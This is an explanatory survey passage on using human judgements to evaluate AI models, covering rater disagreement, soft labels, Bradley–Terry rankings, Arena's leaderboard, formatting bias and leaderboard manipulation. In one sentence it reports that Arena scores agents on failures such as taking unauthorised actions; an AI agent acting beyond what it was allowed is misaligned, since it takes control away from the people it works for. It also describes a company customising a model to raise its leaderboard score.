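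Benchmark makers often give the algorithm some items whose answers they already know. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of what models can see and hear in video clips, holds the labels of a trusted subset fixed so that systematically unreliable raters count for less on the other items. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) starts from 400 human labels when it combines the answers of two language models. This works for a question like whether a dog barks in a clip, but trusted answers about how funny something is would reflect somebody's taste, and the algorithm would spread that taste to the rest of the data.

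### A consensus that most raters did not choose

Simpler rules can also go wrong. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments. Three raters saw each comment and could choose several of 27 emotions or "neutral". If no two raters chose the same emotion, two more people rated the comment. The comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" got the label "approval" on two votes out of five.

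An emotion needed two votes, which is a majority of three raters but a minority of five. The rule is therefore most lenient on the comments that divided raters most. Two raters are also more likely to match by chance in a group of five, which has ten possible pairs, than in a group of three, which has three.

At least two raters agreed on an emotion for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. So for 63% of the comments, exactly two raters chose the best-supported label.

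Kucharski compared the individual raters with the consensus and found that most matched it poorly. A language model that Demszky and colleagues trained on the consensus labels scored higher than 87% of the raters. Its F1 score was 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the rule for combining answers, rather than gained superhuman insight into emotion, and it did poorly at first on other emotion datasets.

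### Scoring a model against a distribution

The alternative is a *soft label*, which records the share of raters who gave each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on such labels. In one item, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average is 1.25, which suggests the questions are slightly similar, though none of the raters gave that answer. The soft label assigns 25% to each of the four answers.

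A model then has to predict the whole distribution, and its score is the distance between the prediction and the soft label. The *Manhattan distance* adds up the differences in the shares. The *Wasserstein distance*, as *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share further along the scale counts for more. The table compares two invented predictions for a caption.

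| | Unfunny | Somewhat funny | Funny | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model P | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model Q | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models misplace 20% of the readers, model P by one step up the scale and model Q by two. Only the Wasserstein distance reflects this difference, but it treats all steps as equally long, the same assumption that makes averaging ratings on an ordinal scale questionable.

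Earlier rounds of the competition used *cross-entropy*, a standard machine-learning measure that penalises a model for giving a low probability to answers people chose. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because one of them, Giulia Rizzi, had shown with others in earlier work that it behaves oddly. For example, if raters split evenly between two answers, a perfect prediction scores 1 bit. If they are unanimous and the model gives their answer a probability of only 60%, it scores 0.74 bits, which counts as better.

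In the competition's second task, models predicted how each rater would answer. This approach best suits disagreements about taste, because the models learn how each rater differs from the group. But it requires many answers from each person, which anonymous voting sites seldom have.

### Clear items and divided items

Disagreement among raters can also make a model look better than it is. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for language models that replace human raters. One of its datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the humans, and between the human majority and the majority answer from repeated runs of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

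| Items | Share of items | Humans with each other | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the model appears to be as good as a human rater. The other rows show that it does worse than a human rater where the humans agree and better where they don't. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the parity is largely an illusion caused by the items on which humans disagree. Even a model that answers at random benefits from such items. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, they never match each other, but a coin toss will match each of them half the time.

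The comparison with 1.00 is a little unfair to the model, because these items were selected for having all five raters agree, and a sixth would surely have disagreed on some of them. The model's error rates are more informative, because noisy labels are a poor explanation for errors on unanimous items. The model contradicted the unanimous panel on 11% of these items, and on 20% in a similar dataset called SNLI.

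For ratings of quality, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing the distributions of human and machine ratings. Because many datasets have only three ratings per item, they pool all items with the same median human rating and compare the two distributions within each pool. Their measure, a binned version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical. They warn that pooling can hide a model's errors on single items, such as a 4 where every human gave a 1, so they recommend also reporting the results for items on which people agree.

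### How far people agree on what is funny

Raters disagree about funniness more than about most other qualities. In an appendix to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collect published agreement figures for many kinds of judgement, including Krippendorff's alphas of 0.12 and 0.16 for funniness. The studies that reported these two figures also asked whether each text was meant to be humorous.

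| Study | Texts | Ratings per text | Humorous or not | How funny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | 27,282 Spanish tweets | About 4 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Meaney and colleagues | 10,000 English tweets and jokes | 20 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The first row comes from *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* by Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2017), and the second from *SemEval-2021 Task 7* by Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021). *ExPUNations* (2022) also found, in a collection of puns, that people can agree something is a joke without agreeing on how good it is.

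Part of the gap comes from the studies' design. Both mixed jokes with ordinary posts, which makes the first question easy, and then collected funniness ratings only from people who had recognised the text as humorous. The humorous Spanish tweets averaged 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, and agreement statistics tend to be low when most items get similar ratings.

Carelessness seems to explain little of the disagreement. Castro and colleagues began each session with three tweets whose answers were obvious, and set aside the ratings of anyone who got them wrong. That raised the alpha for funniness only from 0.14 to 0.16. Among the eleven people who each rated more than a thousand tweets, it was only 0.26. Agreement isn't always this poor. In a study listed by Spangher and colleagues, seven joke writers reached 0.40 on 80 texts.

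Caption pairs produce more agreement, at least among experts. Zhou and colleagues had five experts choose the funnier of two *New Yorker* captions. Two randomly chosen experts agreed 77% of the time when the crowd had ranked the captions around 10th and 1,000th, and 68% of the time when it had ranked them around 30th and 300th, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### A stable average that few people share

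An average can be very stable even when individuals hardly agree. Suppose 55% of the public prefers one caption to another. Two random people then give the same answer 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But in a poll of 1,000 people, the more popular caption will win about 99.9% of the time. A second poll of 1,000 new people would almost certainly give the same result, even though 45% of the public disagrees with it.

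Real data show the same contrast. Spangher and colleagues cite a study of how sarcastic synthetic speech sounds, in which a single listener's ratings had a reliability of 0.15 and the average of 66 listeners' ratings had a reliability of 0.92. Meaney and colleagues averaged 20 ratings per text, and by the Spearman–Brown formula those averages have a reliability of nearly three-quarters, despite the alpha of 0.12. High reliability doesn't mean that a typical member of the population would agree with the averages.

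### The winner depends on who rates

It also says nothing about a different population. Suppose two groups of readers, G and H, give two captions the following average ratings.

| | Group G | Group H | Pool with 60% G | Pool with 50% G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption P | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Caption Q | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.58 | 1.60 |

P wins if more than 57% of the raters come from group G, and Q wins otherwise. The mix matters because the groups differ in taste, not just in harshness. Collecting more ratings from the same pool only makes that pool's winner more certain.

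*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) looked for such differences in the ratings from their 2021 study. Men gave higher funniness ratings than women in 53% of comparisons, a difference so small that it would seldom change a ranking by itself. But women also rated jokes as less funny when they found them generally offensive, while men's ratings showed almost no such link. The link was also stronger among older raters. A pool with more young men would therefore favour offensive jokes, even if every member rated honestly.

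Women and men ranked two of the published jokes in opposite order. Women gave a pun about helping blind children an average of 1.3 and men gave it 2.0, while a pun set outside a gay bar got 2.6 from women and 1.6 from men. At these averages, the first joke scores higher overall only if women make up less than about 24% of the raters. The example isn't typical, because the researchers picked these jokes for the large gap in how offensive men and women found them. Some of the reversal may also be chance, since with 20 raters per text, the gap between men's and women's averages has a standard error of around 0.6.

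Meaney and colleagues recruited equal numbers of raters from four age groups, but most datasets aren't balanced this way. All 82 raters for *GoEmotions* were native English speakers from India, though Demszky and colleagues cite evidence that emotion judgements by Indian and American English speakers largely follow the same dimensions. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that when a model's users need to agree with its decisions, the test data should represent those users' preferences. A team can reweight ratings to match the intended audience if it knows each rater's group and has kept the individual ratings, not just the winning label.

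### One label or the whole distribution

For questions with a right answer, a single label is usually better, since there is no reason to preserve raters' mistakes. It is also enough for a benchmark meant only to predict which caption most readers prefer. A single label needs fewer ratings and gives a score that is easy to understand. If 60% of the public would call a caption funny, the share of five raters who call it funny has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 130 raters. The caption contest has enough ratings to support soft labels for individual items, but a dataset with three or five raters per item mostly doesn't.

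A distribution also doesn't separate taste from error, because it includes careless clicks along with sincere ones. For one dataset in the LeWiDi competition, four people explained their labels and later judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. If someone rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. This method works less well for jokes, because people often can't say why they laughed. Showing readers some captions twice might work better, since a reader who gives the same unusual rating both times is more likely to have unusual taste than to have made a mistake.

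Predicting disagreement may be hard too. One task in Meaney and colleagues' 2021 competition was to predict which jokes would divide raters more than the median joke did. The best F1 score was 0.630, and five of the leading teams scored 0.624, the same score a program would get by calling every joke divisive. The result is weak evidence of what is possible now, because the models were much weaker than today's and many jokes must have been so close to the median that their labels were nearly arbitrary.

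The case for keeping every rating is stronger than the case for always scoring models against the full distribution of ratings. Researchers can compute a majority label from the individual ratings whenever they need one, but they can't reverse the process. A caption benchmark could score models on the caption most readers preferred, and report results separately for pairs with a clear favourite and pairs that split the readers. Separate results would help because a model that picks the less popular caption in a 51 to 49 split is marked wrong even though 49% of readers made the same choice.

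## Turning pairwise votes into model rankings

A reader who clicks "unfunny" at nearly everything lowers the average of every caption she sees. If the website showed her two captions and asked which was funnier, her strictness would make no difference, because it applies to both. She wouldn't have to decide where "somewhat funny" begins, and nobody would have to decide how many points it is worth. But her vote would show only which caption is better, so even if 70% of readers prefer one caption to another, both may be very funny or both may be very unfunny.

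### Comparisons against rubrics and ratings

Two recent studies seem to disagree on whether people also judge better when they compare. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, such as precision and completeness. Then 51 practising lawyers compared answers in pairs on half of their tasks. On the rest, they scored each answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of points that earn or lose marks, which legal experts had written for that task.

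| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the individual judgements do because pooling votes magnifies a small advantage. Each pair of levels within a task got about 17 comparisons. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. At 54%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

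The intended order is the one Yang and colleagues asked Claude to produce, which may not be the true order of quality. The answers intended as better were also longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers in some pairs to make them the longer ones, and had lawyers judge 300 such comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. By that estimate, the lawyers' comparisons would have matched the intended order about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly more often than the rubrics did. This may be too harsh on the comparisons, since rubric scores can benefit from length too, and a legal answer may be long because it covers more.

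*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, also objects that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single point of the rubric, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so the rubrics mostly failed to detect the differences.

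Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that people agreed no more when comparing answers than when rating them. Two of 33 graduate students judged each of 720 conversations, which came with two possible chatbot answers. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5, and at another time chose the better of the two and said how much better it was. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. For a fairer test, each student's ratings were converted into a preference for the higher-rated answer. Kappa was then 0.38, practically the same as the 0.40 for the direct choices. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices in only 60% of cases, so the two methods may be measuring somewhat different things.

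The studies are compatible because Dsouza and Kovatchev measured how far raters agree, while Yang and colleagues measured whether judgements recover an order fixed in advance. The lawyers' comparisons weren't especially reliable either, since a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others only 66% of the time. Scoring with a detailed legal rubric is also very different from giving a single overall rating. The caption contest's question is much closer to what the students did, so *JudgmentBench* gives little reason to expect pairwise votes to rank captions better.

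### Scores from wins and losses

A set of votes on pairs doesn't yet rank anything. The usual way to get a ranking is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a score βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Equal scores mean even chances, and the chances depend only on the difference between the scores. The formula is easier to use by hand with strengths sᵢ = e^βᵢ, because it then becomes

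P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose people cast 90 votes on three chatbots.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 22 | 8 |
| B and C | 22 | 8 |
| A and C | 22 | 8 |

A won 44 times, B 30 times and C 16 times. The best-fitting strengths are those that make these votes most probable. It turns out that they are also the strengths at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. To find them, we start with a strength of 1 for every model and repeatedly replace each strength with

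the model's wins ÷ the sum, over its opponents, of (votes on the pair) / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

In the first round, A's strength is 44 / (30/2 + 30/2) = 1.47, B's is 30/30 = 1 and C's is 16/30 = 0.53. Only the ratios matter, so we can divide all three by C's strength.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 |

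With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should win 4/6 of its 30 votes against B and 4/5 of its 30 votes against C. That makes 20 + 24 = 44 wins, which matches its actual total. The expected and actual totals also match for B and C.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model with strength s has a rating of 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so each doubling of strength adds about 120 points. If B's rating is 1,000, A's is 1,120 and C's is 880. The constant is arbitrary, since adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1,120 therefore doesn't show whether A's answers are good.

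Ranking models by their share of votes won ignores the strength of their opponents. Suppose a fourth model, D, has been compared only with C and won 20 of 30 votes. Its win rate is 67%, compared with 50% for B. But B and D are both twice as strong as C, so they get the same rating. The rating model also predicts that A would beat D two times out of three, although the two have never been compared directly.

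### Ties, divided voters and circles

The formula does not account for ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of votes on Arena, counts a tie as half a win for each side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a study of a French site like Arena, leaves ties out. If 30 of 100 votes favour A, 10 favour B and 60 are ties, counting ties as half-wins puts A ahead by 60 to 40, or 70 points. Leaving them out puts A ahead by 30 to 10, or 191 points. The choice usually affects the size of the gaps between models more than their order. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ratings without ties, the correlation with the original ratings was 0.999.

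A bigger assumption is that a single score per model can represent all voters. Suppose 60% of votes come from people who choose A over B nine times out of ten, and 40% from people who choose A only two times out of ten. A wins 62% of the votes and leads by 85 points, which suggests a mild preference for A that neither group has. As with average ratings, the winner depends on who votes and how often. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

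Voters' combined preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With equally many votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts an even split everywhere, which is wrong for every pair. If the site instead collects 60 votes on A and B but only 30 on each of the other pairs, A ranks first, 23 Elo points ahead of C, even though voters prefer C to A.

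### How Arena ranks chatbots

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project by students and professors mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure. A visitor types any question or request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers discard conversations in which a model's or company's name appears, because the voter may have known which model was answering.

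Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. They give more weight to votes on pairs the site seldom shows, so that the ranking reflects what would happen if the site showed every pair equally often. In the circular example, this correction makes the three models equal again. It also lets the site choose pairs efficiently, and Chiang and colleagues propose favouring those for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most.

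Each model gets a score with a confidence interval. Its approximate rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The intervals can be very wide when a ranking has few votes. On 21 December 2025, a page of LMArena's *Text Arena* ranked 178 models on just 52,096 votes. The model in first place, from the Chinese company Baidu, had 179 votes, a score of 1503 ± 47, and a listed range of possible ranks from 1 to 38.

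Arena has since become a large business. According to Sacra's company profile *Arena owns model feedback loop*, it sells evaluations to model developers, and by June 2026 it had collected 82 million votes and had 10 million visitors a month. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists separate rankings for text, code, documents, search, images and video. In June 2026 the company added a ranking of AI agents that also uses signs of how well a session went, such as whether users download the files it produced or have to try again. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which scores agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions.

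Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the resulting votes in its rankings. These votes tend to involve longer and harder requests. A model's score can therefore change because people are voting on different conversations, even if the model and the voters are the same.

Small score differences between top models mean little. In a comparison of prices and scores that Arena published in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1506 points and its older Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505. A one-point lead corresponds to winning 50.1% of votes between two models. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model that costs about a four-hundredth as much as Fable 5, scored 200 points lower, so it should win nearly one in four votes against Fable 5.

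### Formatting as an extra term

Voters may prefer an answer partly for its looks. To estimate how much looks matter, researchers add terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ could be how much more bold text A's answer contains than B's, measured in standard deviations of that difference. The coefficient γ₁ measures how strongly bold text is associated with winning, and the scores β reflect the preferences that the measured features don't account for. Arena uses the same method to correct two biases in the votes from its converted chats. Voters in those chats favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

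Zilinskas and colleagues applied the method to compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in 2024. Their main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. They counted only text that was visible when the person voted, and estimated the effects of five formatting features together.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% |
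| Lists | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (could be chance) |

A 19% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 54%, or 30 Elo points. When Zilinskas and colleagues also included length, readability and variety of vocabulary, the estimate for bold text fell to 11%, because long answers tend to contain more of it. Varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. The effects of features that usually occur together are hard to separate, so none of these percentages is the effect of just adding bold text to an answer.

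Adjusting for formatting changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models (75%) by a statistically significant amount. That count overstates the effect, because the ratings always average 1,000, so lowering the models that format heavily raises the rest, and with this many votes even small shifts are significant. The adjusted ratings have a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. Some models did move a long way, with Mistral Large falling from 3rd to 24th and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rising from 45th to 27th. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses different data and a different adjustment, turning the adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

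### Whether formatting is a bias

If the ranking is supposed to show which answers people prefer, it needs no adjustment for formatting, because a liking for headers and bold text is part of that preference. Adjusted scores estimate which model would win if both answers had the same formatting. That estimate is useful to someone who treats votes as a proxy for correctness or thoroughness, since formatting can attract votes without improving either.

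But adjusting for formatting may also remove some real quality. Good formatting can help readers find and understand the content, and stronger models may format better because they organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues found some signs that voters reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning on coding requests (+13%) and lower odds on writing tasks (−6%). Bold text was associated with winning in most kinds of task but not in translation, where it has no obvious purpose. These comparisons are rough, since simple keyword rules sorted the requests and left about a third unclassified.

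In the joint analysis with length and language, bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% after several. This could also be a sign of bias, since people who have read more may rely less on appearances. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or may have been dissatisfied with the first answers.

Adjusted rankings don't agree better than raw ones with tests of knowledge and reasoning. Zilinskas and colleagues tried seven benchmarks, and the formatting-adjusted ranking had a slightly lower correlation than the raw one with all of them, though every difference could be due to chance. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. These results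 provide no evidence that adjustment brings a ranking closer to capability, and they tentatively suggest that adjusting for all three moves it further away.

A better test would show people the same answers with and without formatting. Until someone runs that test on a large scale, it makes sense to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. A model that ranks high on both is a safer choice than one whose high rank depends on the adjustment. The right adjustment may also differ between uses. In August 2025 Arena went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for its search ranking, after noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chats.

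### Voters who become stricter

Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters judge whether either answer is good enough, which a comparison alone can't show. Chen and colleagues used it to test whether voters' standards rose as chatbots improved. They needed models that stayed the same, so they kept only dated versions that companies promise not to alter and models whose weights are public. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then measured how the verdicts on each pair changed over time.

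For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs met often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters' choices between the models hardly changed. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend, with a margin of error of about two points over the seven months or so of data. (It did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models.)

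Harder questions might explain part of the trend, but it fell only to 1.63 points a month when Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, difficulty and subject, and it was still 1.30 for easy questions in English. They relied on labels for these adjustments because they had no access to the questions themselves. Stricter people joining doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters were identified by network address, which more than one person may share. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote.

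Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average model from May 2023, with ties counting as half. Yet people called both answers bad about as often at the end of the data (20.6% of all votes) as at the beginning (19.4%). The obvious explanation is that people got used to better chatbots, though we can't tell from the data whether they demanded more or only became better at spotting flaws. The data end in August 2024, so the trend may have slowed or stopped since.

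This is good evidence that comparisons hold up better over time than absolute judgements. But ratings based on comparisons can still shift if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and ordinary ties stay at 19%. When "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the rating gap between the two models shrinks from 77 points to 68, even though voters' views on which is better haven't changed.

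A site can correct the absolute judgements for drift by continuing to include some unchanged models, much as speech testers include the same reference recordings in every test. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift for each model from pairs that didn't include that model. Subtracting this drift cut the average trend on the model's own pairs from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The caption contest can't make this correction because it never asks readers to rate last year's captions again.

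### Careless votes and close races

Random votes pull the result for every pair of models towards an even split. If a tenth of votes are random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of the time appears to win 68%, and its rating lead shrinks from 147 points to 131. This hardly affects the order of the ranking as long as random votes are equally common for all pairs. People who always click the left-hand answer have a similar effect, provided the site puts each model on the left half the time.

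Votes meant to sway the ranking, such as those from people who want a particular model to rise, are more dangerous. Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flags users whose voting pattern is very unlikely. Arena has removed votes from statistically unusual users since September 2025. Like the methods for weeding out bad raters, such a filter can also catch honest people with rare tastes.

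How much a few votes matter depends on how close the models' scores are. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing five was enough. They had picked the five for their influence, and random changes of similar size barely affected the ranking. In another dataset of 3,355 votes, they had to remove 92.

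A result that depends on five votes out of 57,477 mostly shows that the two leading models were practically tied, which should already be clear from their confidence intervals. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also looked for changes large enough to lift the lower model's whole interval above the higher model's. These took about 13 times as many votes on average, which is still a small share of most datasets. But that number is a much better measure of whether a ranking can be trusted than the number needed to swap first place between two nearly equal models.

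### Choosing which score to publish

A company can raise its ranking without changing any votes by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom had entered models on Arena for Cohere, a rival company, also objected that only some companies knew private testing was possible.

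To show that luck alone could raise a model's score, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. The intervals were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

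The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues describe the gain in their simulation as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each gains about 11 points. A rough check supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes in fairly even matches, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical models would be about 14 points too high. New votes after the release then gradually remove the error.

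New votes don't help if the chosen version suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users. According to an Arena statement reproduced on software developer Willison's blog (2025), the high-scoring version of Llama 4 was customised for human preference, and Meta should have made that clearer. Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the test uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as its judge, so the results are not direct evidence about human votes.

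Arena defends private testing by arguing that any company may do it and that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also publishes only the score of the version that a company releases. Willison found this unconvincing because the public never sees the scores of discarded versions. Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until they have collected enough votes after release. This deals with lucky scores, but readers still can't tell whether a model was the best of two versions or of 27.

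## Editors' picks, acceptances and upvotes as labels

Spangher and colleagues built their dataset, CreativePreferences, from found judgements, which people had already made for their own purposes. For example, an editor picks three captions to fill a page, or a programmer accepts a change to a project and will have to maintain it. Visitors to Arena, by contrast, vote because the site asks them which of two answers is better. CreativePreferences covers 2.8 million texts and has 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including mathematics, law, fiction and humour.

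About 93% of the dataset's 317 million judgements are reactions to news outlets' tweets (219 million) or jokes on Reddit (76 million). Only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals. The table gives one example of each of the three kinds of choice.

| Kind | Texts | Counts as chosen | Counts as not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper verdict | Proposed changes to software | The project merged the change | The project closed it without merging |
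| Expert curation | Very short stories | In the annual Top 50 of the magazine *Wigleaf* | On the same year's longlist only |
| Community vote | Stories on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | A score of 10 or more | A lower score |

In these examples, an item could end up in the last column without anyone judging it bad. Every story on *Wigleaf*'s longlist had already impressed an editor, and some of those that missed the Top 50 may have won prizes elsewhere. Software projects reject changes for many reasons besides poor code, such as timing or other priorities. The identity of the project alone predicts whether a change will be accepted with an AUC of 0.706, where guessing gives 0.5. A model that used automatic checks and written criteria for good code reached only 0.632.

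### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

Formatting gave away the caption contest's finalists, and the *Wigleaf* task had a similar problem. Spangher and colleagues first downloaded *Wigleaf*'s Top 50 stories from live websites where they could, and the longlisted ones from a web archive. The source of a text then predicted its label with an AUC of 0.90. When they took every story from the archive, the source no longer predicted the label, and the AUC of a simple classifier based on the stories' words fell from 0.799 to 0.541.

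They call a feature *spurious* if it predicts the label because of how an item was collected, selected or presented, rather than because of its quality. To find such features, they first shuffle the words of each text. If a supposed measure of comic timing still predicts the label, it must be picking up vocabulary, length or formatting. They then compare only items that share a suspect property, such as length or period, and check whether the feature still predicts the label. Finally, they use a language model to judge whether the feature measures the quality of the work or its circumstances.

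If a spurious feature occurs in more than 60% of items, Spangher and colleagues compare only items that share it. If they can delete it from the texts, they do. Otherwise, they estimate how much of a model's score the spurious features predict and subtract that part.

As a test, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The procedure caught it, even when they disguised the mark as a point of comic craft. But the statistical tests flagged only six of the 68 features already on their list of spurious features for jokes, and the language model's verdict decided the rest. Some reliance on judgement is unavoidable, because if longer stories get more upvotes, no statistic can show whether readers value length or whether the pattern is an accident of how the researchers sampled the stories.

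### How much of a preference fits into written criteria

The main purpose of CreativePreferences is to find out how much of a group's preference people could write down. For each task, Spangher and colleagues trained one model on scores for written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning", along with automatic checks. A language model had scored each text on each criterion. They trained another model directly on the texts and labels. For story upvotes, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Relative to guessing, the criteria therefore captured

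(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

of the preference that the full model could predict. They put the share at 85% or more for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks vary more than this, and in one coding task the criteria missed 28%.

The criteria came closest to the full model on expert curation and fell furthest behind on community votes. The median gap in AUC was 0.022 for curation, 0.044 for verdicts and 0.047 for votes. Curators may choose on grounds they can explain because they have to defend their choices. But no model predicted curation well, which also limited how large the gap could be. Posted rules also narrow the gap. Reddit moderators are enforcing such rules when they remove jokes, and the criteria almost matched the full model there (0.904 against 0.923).

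Most of the remaining 43% of the preference for stories can apparently be put into words about each particular story, though not into a checklist that applies to all of them. In a further experiment, a language model described each story in about 60 words without access to its score. A model trained only on these descriptions recovered 77% of the advantage that training on the full stories had over the criteria.

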